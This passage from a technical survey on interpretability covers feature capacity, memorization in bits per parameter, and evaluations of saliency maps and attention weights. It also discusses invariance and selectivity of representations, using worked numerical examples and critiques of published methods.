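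The arrangement also depends on the task. In the reconstruction networks of Elhage and colleagues, many features had a capacity close to 1/2 because they formed opposed pairs. In the model of Scherlis and colleagues, all the features that shared dimensions formed one large group, so each unit responded to many of them. Neither result predicts the arrangement in a large trained network. Shi and colleagues describe cases where random starting weights lead several features to share a unit even though there are enough dimensions for all of them. A low capacity therefore doesn't prove that a layer has too few dimensions.

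### What feature capacity leaves out

Feature capacity depends only on the vectors, so it doesn't measure how well a network recovers the features from real inputs. If the three colours occur one at a time, the ReLU procedure recovers them exactly, but if they occur together in equal amounts, they cancel out. Each colour's capacity is 2/3 in both cases.

Recovery also depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear decoder needs a number of dimensions that grows roughly with the square of the number of features present at once. For methods that search for the smallest set of features that could explain an activation, the required number of dimensions can grow linearly with the number of features present, apart from a logarithmic factor. These results concern storing features, and computing new ones can require more dimensions. For one family of yes-or-no features, the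 number a layer can represent grows exponentially with its dimensions. But if a network of limited depth must be able to compute any set of features in the family, the number it can compute grows no faster than roughly the square of its width.

For a trained network, researchers also have to estimate the vectors before they can calculate capacities. If they use a sparse autoencoder, its errors carry over to the capacities, and the results vary from one training run of the autoencoder to the next.

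### Capacity lost in later training

A network that learns one task and then another often becomes much worse at the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) uses feature capacity to distinguish two ways this can happen.

In one, the feature loses capacity, either because its vector turns towards another feature's vector or because it shrinks. Take the two opposed features again, and suppose that later training halves the length of the first vector. Its capacity falls from 1/2 to

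(1/4)² / [(1/4)² + (1/2)²] = 0.2,

while the other feature's capacity rises to 0.8. A feature with a dimension to itself would keep its capacity of 1 however much it shrank, until it vanished completely.

In the other, a feature keeps its capacity but its vector changes, so later layers that still rely on the old vector decode the feature incorrectly. Adjusting those layers can fix this.

Masip and colleagues analysed a simple model in which a linear readout uses the features to predict a label. If the second task never activates a feature from the first, ordinary gradient descent does not change that feature's vector. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights, can still make the feature fade. The largest changes occur when both tasks use the same features to support opposite answers. In experiments with versions of this model, greater depth made forgetting worse. As a case study, the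 researchers also traced features in a vision transformer that learned CIFAR-10 in stages.

They overstate the damage that a loss of capacity must cause when they write that a perfect linear readout is possible only if a feature's vector is perpendicular to all the others. If two features have the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), their capacities are 1/2 and 4/5. With strengths a and b, they give the two units activations of a + b and b. Subtracting the second activation from the first gives a, so a linear readout can recover both strengths exactly. Overlap makes the readout more sensitive to noise, but it rules out a perfect linear readout of every feature only when some vectors are linear combinations of others, as they must be when there are more features than dimensions.

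### Bits stored in the weights

Memorization capacity concerns a model's weights instead of its activations. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured it as follows:

1. Generate sequences of random tokens, which contain no general pattern to learn. For example, 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities contain 64 × 11 = 704 bits.
2. Train a model on the sequences. A sequence to which the model assigns probability p can then be encoded in −log₂ p bits. If p is 2⁻¹⁰⁴, the code takes 104 bits, so the model has memorized 600 of the 704.
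3. Add up the memorized bits over all the sequences.
4. Repeat with larger datasets until the total stops rising, and divide the highest total by the number of parameters.

Measured this way, the capacity of small GPT-type transformers with 80,000 to 6.9 million parameters averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers. Individual results ranged from 2.86 to 4.23. Doubling the precision added only 9%, so most of the extra bits stored nothing about the data.

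Ordinary text contains patterns that also apply to new text. To separate these patterns from memorization, Morris and colleagues compared each model with a larger one trained on much more text. Models memorized more of their training text as the dataset grew, until they reached their capacity. With still more data, they memorized less and learned more general patterns. Memorization capacity therefore helps predict when a model can no longer lower its training error just by memorizing examples.

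### Why the estimates differ

*Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimated that language models can store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, measured on facts such as the capital of a country, even when each parameter has only 8 bits. At this rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together. This estimate applies when each fact appears about 1,000 times during training. With 100 appearances, capacity falls to 1 bit per parameter.

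Two papers measured how much random data models memorize in other settings. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) trained transformers on examples with random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studied adapters, small sets of extra weights trained while the original model stays fixed.

| Source | What the model memorized | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | 3.5 to 3.8 |
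| *Physics of Language Models* | Facts | 2 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random tokens, in an adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B | At least 2.0 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 |

The adapter result is a lower bound, partly because training was short and partly because the method counts a sequence only if its code becomes shorter than 704 bits, the length needed without any model. The original models are fitted to ordinary text, so their codes for random sequences start out longer than that. In one experiment on a smaller Qwen model, training shortened the codes for unseen random sequences from 1,068 bits to about 840. The adapter had learned something about random tokens in general, but its measured capacity was zero because no training sequence's code fell below 704 bits.

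Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that earlier studies underestimated how well capacity grows with model size because they trained models too briefly and tuned their settings too little. They generated between 45 and 49,920 random facts and looked for the smallest one-layer transformer that could memorize all of them. They showed each model every fact up to 40,000 times and searched extensively for the best training settings. The width needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so each fixed increase in width multiplied the number of facts a model could memorize by the same factor. Adding layers at a fixed width helped less, as the number of facts memorized grew more slowly than the number of layers.

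The logarithmic result is compatible with a limit on the number of bits per parameter, although it seems to exceed such a limit, because it doesn't count the parameters in the embedding table. This table holds one vector for each entity and relation. It grew with the number of facts in these experiments and must have held much of the information. For example, a one-layer model of width 16 has 3,312 parameters outside the table, which can hold at most about 106,000 bits at 32 bits each. Storing 50,000 random facts with 1,000 possible answers each would take about 500,000 bits.

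*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses factual capacity to estimate the size of models whose parameter counts are unpublished. It cites a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which would imply between 500 billion and 1 trillion parameters for a model that had stored 2 trillion bits of facts. The true number could be higher, because the model may not have filled its capacity and may also store things other than facts.

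## Attention: which parts of the input the output depends on

Attention here means the pixels or words that an output depends on, not a transformer's attention weights. A network's answer can depend on only a few parts of an image even when a layer has the capacity to represent all of them. A transformer computes its attention weights while producing an answer, but researchers have to estimate which pixels or words the answer depended on. They usually present the estimate as a heatmap over the input, also called a saliency map.

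### CLEAR: colouring each region by class

Kumar, Wong and Taylor (2017), in *Explaining the Unexplained*, wanted to show which class each region of an image supports, as well as where the network's response comes from. Their method, CLEAR (class-enhanced attentive response), suits networks whose last convolutional layer has one feature map per class. It has four steps:

1. For each class c, keep only that class's response in the last layer and project it back to the pixels, by applying each layer's kernels in reverse order and undoing the pooling. This gives an attentive response map, R(x|c), with one value for each pixel x.
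2. At each pixel, find the class with the strongest response, Ĉ(x) = argmax_c R(x|c).
3. Record the strength of that response, D(x) = R(x|Ĉ(x)).
4. Draw the class as a colour and the strength as brightness.

If the response at one pixel is 0.6 for class 0 and 0.9 for class 5, a heatmap for class 0 shows a fairly bright pixel, while CLEAR shows a brighter pixel in the colour for class 5.

Kumar and colleagues describe an example from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. A network misclassified a 0, and the heatmap for 0 did not explain why, because it was strong on the correct curves. The CLEAR map showed that almost all the strong responses were for other classes. In MNIST, the bottom curve supported class 0 in both a correctly classified 0 and a misclassified one, but the dominant class in the misclassified one was 5. The network's output already gives the winning class, and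 CLEAR adds which parts of the image supported it.

A map that shows only the strongest class in each region can hide the reason for an answer. Suppose an image has three regions, and class 5 has a response of 4 in each. Class 0 has a response of 5 in the first region only, and class 6 has a response of 5 in the second only. Class 5 has the largest total, 12 against 5 for each of the others, but the map shows it in only one region. The number of colours also limits these maps. For a collection of 120 dog breeds, Kumar and colleagues used only ten, because a map with more would be too hard to read. Each map also describes only one image, so it can't replace an invariance score.

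### Masking the highlighted regions

To test the maps, Kumar and colleagues found the regions of each image that drove the response for its true class. They then removed either those regions or everything else, and filled the gaps with background on MNIST and grey on SVHN.

| Image shown to the network | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 99.26% | 92.60% |
| Only the highlighted regions | 79.89% | 69.12% |
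| Everything except the highlighted regions | 43.45% | 54.46% |

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the current names for these two tests, sufficiency for keeping only the top features and comprehensiveness for removing them. On both datasets, removing the highlighted regions harmed performance more than removing the rest. The networks still recognized about half the digits without the highlighted regions, compared with about 10% for guessing. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the networks relied instead on similar features elsewhere, such as the repeated curves of a 3.

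The experiment had no control with random regions of the same size. If the highlighted regions covered most of each digit, almost any regions that large might have given similar results. The true label also determined which regions were kept, so their shape could have provided information about the label.

A more general problem is that a masked image is unlike any image in the training data. Accuracy may fall because the mask removed useful information or because the masked image looks strange. It may even look like something else, since an 8 without its left side resembles a 3.

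Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant value, and a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore held most of the information needed to classify the photographs, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

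Networks can also classify the mask as an object. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out square patches of photographs, and a ResNet-50 predicted classes such as "crossword puzzle" and "jigsaw puzzle". Once a quarter of the image was black, its predictions had little to do with the visible part. A vision transformer can instead omit the tokens for the missing patches. With those tokens omitted, it usually kept its original prediction or predicted a related class.

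The way parts of the input are removed affects comparisons between explanation maps. Jain and colleagues blacked out the regions that an explanation method ranked highest and counted how often the ResNet's answer changed. The ResNet's own maps did no better than random maps or maps made for a different network. When they dropped tokens from the transformer instead, using the transformer's own maps changed its answers fastest, as it should.

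Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR (remove and retrain). It replaces the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image, trains new networks on the altered images, and measures how far accuracy falls. By this test, three common kinds of map were no better than a random ranking, but two methods that combine maps from many noisy copies of an image did much better.

One weakness of ROAR is that it tests new networks, which may learn to use information that the original one ignored. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, also found that processing a map without using the network or the data often improved its score, because ROAR favours blurry maps. Such processing can't add information about the network, so a better ROAR score doesn't prove that a map is more accurate.

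### Randomizing the network

A map that describes what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways. In one test, they reset the weights to random values, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the map each time. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorized over 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

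The table gives the results of the first test for five methods:

| Method | How it scores a pixel | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How much a small change in the pixel changes the class score | The map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Adds up the last convolutional feature maps, weighted by their effect on the class score | The map changes |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
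| Integrated gradients | Averages gradients between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two images | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back | The map hardly changes |

Multiplying by the input explains the middle result. For example, four pixels might have values 0, 0, 1 and 1, where the last two belong to a digit. If the gradients are 3, −2, 1 and −4, the products are 0, 0, 1 and −4. With random gradients of −1, 5, −2 and 3, they are 0, 0, −2 and 3. Both maps highlight the digit and leave the background blank, although the second reflects nothing the network has learned.

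Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no trained network. The results looked strikingly similar, so a map that outlines the right object is weak evidence about the network. Kumar, Menkovski and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Anatomy Classification Through Attentive Response Maps*, applied such maps to X-rays. They concluded that their most accurate network used the same landmarks as a human expert, because its maps followed the outlines of particular bones. An edge detector would highlight many of the same outlines, so the maps are weak support for that conclusion. The researchers also combined the maps of 25 units because that number brought the result closer to the anatomical landmarks, so the agreement is partly a product of their choice.

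CLEAR's projection resembles an older method, deconvolution. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) analysed deconvolution and guided backpropagation in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They proved that in a convolutional network with enough random filters, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image, whichever class it is supposed to explain. Deconvolution does much the same if the network uses max pooling. In a trained VGG-16, both methods gave nearly the same map for any two classes, while gradient maps differed much more between classes.

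It is unclear how far this applies to CLEAR, because the proof depends on setting negative values to zero during the backward pass, and CLEAR's published equations don't include that step. But CLEAR assigns a strongest class to every pixel even if the weights are random, so a colourful map is not evidence of learning. Neither paper reports a randomization test of CLEAR.

Passing a randomization test proves little by itself. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out that a map of pure noise passes easily because it changes completely every time. But an accurate map should keep some of its structure when only the later layers are randomized. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can depend on it, so the lake should stay dark in the maps from before and after randomization. Guided backpropagation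 did worse than gradients on the randomization test but better on a masking test that replaced regions with blurred copies.

The result also depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed the test in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), where the images contained several objects and only one determined the label. The test is therefore useful for rejecting a map that stays the same after every weight has changed, but not for ranking the methods that pass.

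### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods still get different results on the randomization test. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces SEAMS, which looks for a sufficient set of pixels. With all the weights randomized, the regions it selected had an intersection over union of only 0.042 with the original ones. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that maps from its SplitLRP method had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the last three layers of VGG16 were randomized. Some similarity is reasonable when the earlier layers are intact, but an unchanged ranking suggests that the map doesn't depend on how the last layers use their input.

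The results of masking tests depend heavily on what replaces the masked pixels. A replacement should remove information while keeping the image similar to the training data, but *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that the replacements that removed the most information also made images least like the training data.

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) show how this can change a conclusion. They tested seven methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or lesion-free. They removed patches in order of importance and measured the area under the curve of the model's confidence. A lower area is better, because confidence should fall quickly when the most important patches are removed first.

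| Order of removal | Black patches | Patches hidden from the attention computation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |

With black patches, every method looked about as good as a random order. Hiding the patches from the attention computation instead separated the methods clearly. The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans, so the ranking may not hold for stronger models.

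Other evaluations compare maps with regions that experts have marked. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, applied five methods to 11 image models. Their main score is the share of the map's K highest-valued pixels that fall inside the expert's region, where K is the number of pixels in that region. Larger models did not reliably score higher.

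The scores need a baseline, because a random map would on average score the share of the image that the region covers:

| Dataset | Area the experts marked | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pets | 29.7% | 0.29 to 0.46 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 18.1% | 0.20 to 0.38 |
| Collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) | 1.4% | 0.01 to 0.03 |

Many of the maps were only modestly better than random, even though the models classified the pets and COVID-19 images almost perfectly. The models did fairly well on collapsed lungs, with an AUC (the chance of ranking a positive image above a negative one) between 0.77 and 0.87. A low score could mean that the map is wrong, or that the map is right and the model uses something outside the region the expert marked. Comparing the map with the expert's markings can't show which is true.

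A high score can also be misleading. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that maps tend to follow whatever stands out visually, whether or not it helps with the task. Benchmarks that insert conspicuous artificial lesions into medical images may therefore make the maps look better than they are. Even an accurate map is of limited use because it shows which inputs matter but not how the model processes them, as Barez and colleagues note.

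### Attention weights as explanations

Transformers seem to offer a map without any estimation. For token i, an attention head computes a weight a_ij for each token j that it can draw on. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the head's output is

Σ_j a_ij v_j,

where v_j is a vector that the head computes from token j. A large weight doesn't guarantee a large contribution, because the vector may be short. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 contributes 0.5.

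In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued that attention weights do not explain a model's output. They studied recurrent networks with an attention layer over the words of a text. The weights correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. For many inputs, they also found very different weights that produced almost the same prediction.

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that a second possible explanation doesn't refute the first. Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights one input at a time and left the rest of the network alone, although training had fitted all the parts together. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole networks to give the original predictions with different attention weights. When they used each set of weights as fixed word weights in a simpler model, the original set was more useful than the alternatives. On some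 datasets, however, giving every word the same weight hardly lowered accuracy, so the attention weights could explain little about the predictions there.

The dispute is partly about what counts as an explanation. The alternative attention weights found by Jain and Wallace are strong evidence against using attention weights as explanations if an explanation must be the only account that fits an output, but much weaker evidence if it only has to be a plausible one. Neither side showed that a word's attention weight measures how much the output depends on that word.

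Attention weights are harder to interpret in later layers, because a token's vector there already contains information from other tokens. Attention rollout is meant to correct for this by multiplying the weights along each path and adding up the paths. If token 3's weight on token 2 is 0.5, and token 2's weight on token 1 in the layer before is 0.8, that path contributes 0.4.

Poolpol and colleagues tested both approaches on the MRI scans. When they hid patches from the attention computation, the area was 0.407 for the last layer's weights and 0.413 for rollout, against 0.512 for a random order, so the weights did contain information about which patches mattered. Grad-CAM did better, at 0.336, but it makes a separate map for each class, while attention weights are the same for all classes. When the researchers averaged each method's maps over the classes, Grad-CAM's area rose to 0.475, worse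 than the attention weights, and gradient attention rollout's area rose from 0.336 to 0.409, about the same as theirs. This suggests that part of the two methods' advantage came from making a separate map for each class.

### Attention distance, entropy and sinks

Researchers also use attention weights to describe a head's behaviour without claiming to explain an answer. Attention distance is the average distance between a token and the tokens it draws on:

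distance = Σ_j a_ij × (distance from i to j).

Entropy measures how widely a head spreads its weight:

entropy = −Σ_j a_ij log₂ a_ij.

An attention head that puts all its weight on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that spreads its weight evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. "An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words", the 2020 paper that introduced the vision transformer, reported that some heads in the lowest layers attended to most of the image, while others attended only to nearby patches. The average distance between a patch and the patches it attended to increased with depth.

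Both measures can mislead when a head puts much of its weight on a token that carries little information (an attention sink). Suppose a head puts 0.8 on the first token of a text, 100 places back, and 0.05 on each of the four preceding tokens. Its attention distance is 0.8 × 100 + 0.05 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 80.5, and its entropy is about 1.1 bits. These values suggest a focused head with a long range. But if the first token's vector v_j is close to zero, almost all of the head's output comes from the four preceding tokens. Leaving out the first token and rescaling the other weights to add up to 1 gives a distance of 2.5 and an entropy of 2 bits.

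In 2023 Guangxuan Xiao and other researchers found that language models put a large share of their attention on the first few tokens in most layers, even after the researchers replaced those tokens with line breaks. They attributed this to the requirement that attention weights add up to 1, since a head must still assign its weight somewhere when no token is relevant. When the models could no longer attend to the first tokens, their predictions became much worse.

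Timothée Darcet and other researchers found a related effect in large vision transformers the same year. The models stored information about the whole image in some patches of plain background, and those patches appeared as bright spots in the attention maps. When the researchers added a few extra tokens to the input, the models stored the information there instead, and the spots disappeared.

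## How the measures compare with invariance

A dead unit and a good object detector can both be invariant, so an invariance score should be reported with other measures. The example below shows which of them follow from invariance. Let each input be a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂), and let the only transformation be the reflection that flips the sign of x₂, so that (3, 2) becomes (3, −2). Assume that x₁ and x₂ are independent and symmetrically distributed around zero, each with a variance of 1.

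### Five representations and one reflection

The table gives scores for five representations of these inputs. Normalized variance is how much a unit changes under the reflection, divided by how much it changes between inputs. The "pooled" column adds up the variances of all the units before dividing, as Quiroga and colleagues do for the positions in a feature map.

| Representation | Normalized variance of each unit | Pooled | Exactly invariant? | Injective? |
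|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 1, by rule | 1, by rule | Yes | No |
| x₁ | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| (x₁, ∣x₂∣) | 0 and 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| (x₁, x₂) | 0 and 2 | 1 | No | Yes |
| (x₁, 0.001x₂) | 0 and 2 | 0.000002 | No | Yes |

A representation can't be both exactly invariant and injective, so none in the table is both. If a transformation moves an input x to a different input t(x), an invariant representation is the same for both inputs and so isn't injective. A language model's final vector is almost certainly injective, so it can't be exactly invariant to any paraphrase, though it may come very close. A representation can also lose information without becoming invariant. For example, a representation that keeps only x₂ loses x₁ but still changes under the reflection.

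The three invariant representations lose different amounts of information about the input. If (x₁, |x₂|) is (3, 2), the input was either (3, 2) or (3, −2), so the first representation loses only whether the input was reflected. The second keeps only x₁, so x₂ could be anything, and the third is a constant, which carries no information about the input. Normalized variance can't distinguish the second from the third because it gives every unit in both a score of 0.

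As in the i-RevNet example, the last representation is injective but nearly invariant as a layer. Reflecting a typical input moves it by about 0.002, while switching to another input typically moves it by about 1. Yet the second unit has a normalized variance of 2, the same as in the identity map (x₁, x₂). When x₂ is 1, the unit's values for the input and its reflection are 0.001 and −0.001, with a variance of 2 × 10⁻⁶. Dividing this by the unit's variance across inputs, 10⁻⁶, gives 2. Shrinking the unit doesn't change the score because this division removes the effect of scale.

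Which score is more useful depends on what reads the layer. A linear probe can recover x₂ exactly by giving the second unit a large weight. But if every activation had random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best linear probe would explain only about 1% of the variance of x₂, compared with 99.99% for x₁.

### Losing only the transformation

In *On Invariance and Selectivity in Representation Learning*, Anselmi, Rosasco and Poggio (2015) call a representation selective if two inputs share a representation only when one is a transformation of the other. By this definition, (x₁, |x₂|) is selective, but x₁ is not. A representation that is both invariant and selective gives two inputs the same value exactly when they belong to the same orbit.

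The class selectivity index measures a different kind of selectivity. If the classes are "x₁ positive" and "x₁ negative", a unit that outputs 1 when x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise has an index of 1, the maximum. But the unit isn't selective in the theorem's sense, because it gives (1, 2) and (3, 5) the same value even though neither is a reflection of the other. The theorem's sense doesn't involve classes, and it usually applies to a whole representation.

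Anselmi and colleagues proved that an invariant and selective representation exists for any compact Abelian group of transformations that preserves lengths and angles. In a group, any two transformations can be combined and each can be undone. "Abelian" means that their order doesn't matter, and compactness rules out transformations that go on without limit. Rotations of an image in its own plane qualify, and so does the reflection. The construction has four steps:

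1. Choose a template t, which is a vector of length 1 with as many entries as the input, and apply every transformation g to it.
2. Compute the inner product of the input x with each transformed template.
3. For every threshold b, record the share of transformations for which x · (gt) ≤ b.
4. Repeat for every possible template.

For example, the template (0.6, 0.8) has the reflection (0.6, −0.8). The input (3, 2) has inner products of 3.4 and 0.2 with them, and the reflected input (3, −2) has inner products of 0.2 and 3.4. The third step discards the order of the two numbers, so both inputs get the same representation. Half the sum of the numbers is 1.8, which gives x₁ = 1.8/0.6 = 3. Half their difference is 1.6, which gives |x₂| = 1.6/0.8 = 2. This one template therefore yields exactly (x₁, |x₂|).

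Other choices lose more information. With the template (1, 0), both inner products are 3, whatever the value of x₂. Averaging the two inner products instead of recording their distribution also leaves only x₁. Selectivity therefore depends on the templates and on a nonlinear step before the averaging.

The general proof treats an orbit as a cloud of points. Two inputs have the same cloud only if they belong to the same orbit. A theorem by Cramér and Wold shows that a cloud's projections onto all directions determine it completely, and the inner products are those projections. The procedure resembles a convolutional layer followed by pooling.

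A real network has finitely many templates. Anselmi and colleagues showed that invariance remains exact in this case but selectivity becomes approximate. To estimate the distances between the orbits of n images to within ε, it is enough to have

k ≥ 2/(cε²) × log(n/δ)

random templates, where c is a constant and the estimate fails with probability δ². With δ = 0.01, going from a thousand images to a million raises this number by a factor of only 1.6, but halving ε quadruples it.

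An invariant representation can greatly reduce the number of labelled examples a classifier needs. Suppose an object fits in a window of 20 by 20 pixels and can appear anywhere in an image of 100 by 100. Anselmi and colleagues estimate that a linear classifier needs 100²/20² = 25 times fewer examples if the representation is invariant to the object's position. A representation that is the same for every image is also invariant to position, but a classifier can't learn anything from it, so they also require selectivity.

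The theorem shows that such representations exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. It also doesn't cover rotations that reveal a new side of a solid object, because one photograph doesn't determine what the hidden side looks like. Anselmi and colleagues left a rigorous theory of multilayer networks to later work.

### Invariance over part of a range

Sometimes a task needs invariance to small transformations but not to large ones. Pal, Boddeti and Savvides (2017), in *Emergence of Selective Invariance in Hierarchical Feed Forward Networks*, give the example of a 6, which becomes a 9 when turned upside down. A network that reads digits should ignore small rotations but must respond to a half turn. They call this "selective invariance", a third use of the word.

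If a network is exactly invariant to a small rotation on every image, it is also invariant to any larger rotation made by repeating the small one. For example, if rotating an image by 10 degrees never changed the network's response, 18 such rotations wouldn't change it either, and a 6 and a 9 would get the same response. A network can therefore be invariant to small rotations but not large ones only on some images, such as roughly upright digits. A score measured on upright digits under small rotations is weak evidence of how the network responds to the same digits under large rotations.

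Pal and colleagues let a network learn the weights it uses to pool neighbouring values, to see which ranges it would learn. Many of the learned weights covered one continuous region, some became ordinary averaging, and others discarded their input. Accuracy on photographed house numbers and ImageNet was comparable to that of networks with standard pooling. Networks can thus learn a range of invariance from data, though these results don't show that they need to.

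### Selectivity and invariance in the same unit

Suppose a network has seen a Ford Thunderbird only from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side. To recognize a Thunderbird from the side, it would help to have a unit that responds to Thunderbirds and not to other cars, whatever the viewpoint. *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* measures this by combining two scores for each unit. The researchers average the unit's activation for every combination of category and viewpoint, and rescale these averages to run from 0 to 1. Then

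- selectivity, S = the class selectivity index, with the object categories as the classes
- invariance, I = 1 − (the highest minus the lowest value for the preferred category across viewpoints)
- specialization = √(S × I).

Here is an invented unit:

| | Front | Diagonal | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thunderbird | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Lancer | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A third model | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The average is 0.8 for the Thunderbird and 0.2 for the other cars, so S is (0.8 − 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.6. The Thunderbird's values run from 0.5 to 1, so I is 0.5, and the specialization score is √0.3 ≈ 0.55. A unit that responded only to a Thunderbird seen from the front would have a selectivity of 1 but an invariance of 0, so its specialization would be 0. A unit with constant output would have full invariance and no selectivity. For units that mainly distinguish viewpoints, the researchers swap the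 roles of category and viewpoint.

The researchers trained networks to name both the category and the viewpoint of an object. One dataset contained rendered images of five car models from five ranges of angle, or 25 combinations. Five combinations were set aside for testing, with each model and each angle range appearing in exactly one of them. The researchers then trained networks on increasing numbers of the remaining combinations, always using 3,400 images in total. As the number of training combinations grew, accuracy on the unseen combinations rose substantially, although accuracy on familiar ones fell somewhat. The same happened with photographs of toy vehicles and with digits that varied in position or size.

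Networks that learned the two tasks separately did much better on unseen combinations than networks that shared layers between the tasks. Having more units does not explain this advantage, because separate networks at a quarter of the normal width outperformed a shared network at four times the normal width, even though they had one eighth as many units in total.

The median specialization score in the last convolutional layer likewise rose with the number of combinations and was higher in separate networks. Invariance contributed more to these differences than selectivity did. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational. In one direct intervention, on the digits that varied in position, they removed the network's final pooling step, which reduced category accuracy on unseen combinations to the baseline. Pooling makes a network more invariant to position, so this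 result supports a causal role for invariance, at least for shifts in position.

### Raising the combined score

Sakai, Sunagawa and colleagues (2022), in *Three approaches to facilitate invariant neurons and generalization to out-of-distribution orientations*, tested whether training methods that improve recognition in unfamiliar conditions also raise this score. They used four datasets, three of which varied an object's position or orientation and one its lighting, and three levels of variety in the training data. They compared ordinary training of a ResNet-18 with three changes:

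- training for 1,000 epochs instead of 100
- adjusting how quickly batch normalization updates its running averages
- adding an invariance loss, which penalizes the distance between a layer's representations of two images from the same category.

A constant representation would make the invariance loss zero, but the usual classification loss prevents this because a constant can't identify the category.

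Accuracy in unfamiliar conditions rose by as much as 22.2 percentage points. Across all the networks, its correlation with the combined score of the most specialized units was 0.891. Some of this correlation probably comes from the training data, because networks that saw more combinations tended to have both higher scores and higher accuracy. A stricter test compares each changed network with ordinary training on the same data:

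| Change to training | Accuracy rose when the score rose | Accuracy rose when the score did not |
|---|---|---|
| Longer training | 5 of 6 cases | 4 of 6 |
| Batch normalization | 8 of 10 | 1 of 2 |
| Invariance loss | 10 of 10 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | 23 of 26 | 6 of 10 |

The pattern is in the expected direction but not conclusive. If the score and accuracy were unrelated and the 36 cases independent, a gap at least this large in this direction would appear about 8% of the time. Sakai and colleagues write that the score rises before accuracy does, but the counts show only that the two rises occurred together. In some cases accuracy rose but the score did not, which suggests that a network can generalize in some other way or that the score misses some useful invariance.

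The gains in accuracy may also be hard to reproduce in practice. The researchers chose the training settings that gave the best accuracy on unseen combinations in a separate trial, but someone preparing for unknown conditions would have no such data. Using all three changes together was worse than ordinary training in 7 of 12 cases.

### Ignoring what matters

In these experiments, the network was supposed to ignore the viewpoint when naming the category. Invariance is harmful when the correct answer depends on the property being ignored. If the label in the reflection example depended on the sign of x₂, no classifier could recover the label from (x₁, |x₂|). Even with an injective representation such as (x₁, x₂), a classifier can make the same mistake by using only x₁.

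Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found this second kind of failure in a network similar to i-RevNet but invertible all the way to its output. The first 1,000 output values are the class scores for ImageNet, and the classifier ignores the others. The network's error rate was 29.5%, slightly better than ResNet-18's 30.4%. To find out what the class scores left out, the researchers

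1. ran one image through the network and kept its class scores
2. ran a second image through and kept all the other output values
3. joined the two sets of values and ran the network backwards to obtain a new image.

The new image has exactly the same 1,000 class scores as the first image, but it looks like the second. Nearly any content could be combined with any set of scores. A standard ResNet-152 failed in the same way under an attack that used a search to match the class scores approximately. The invertible network kept the information that people use to recognize the object, but its classifier didn't use it.

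Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the usual training loss, cross-entropy, which gives a network no reason to use more evidence once it can predict the labels. They tested this on digits that came with a second clue. In one version, the position of a single added pixel gave away the class during training, and the pixel was missing from the test images. In another, each class had its own background texture, and the researchers shuffled the textures for the test. They also tried a new loss that trains the network to leave no information about the class in the values that the classifier ignores. These are the error rates after the change:

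| Change | ResNet | Invertible network | Invertible network, new loss |
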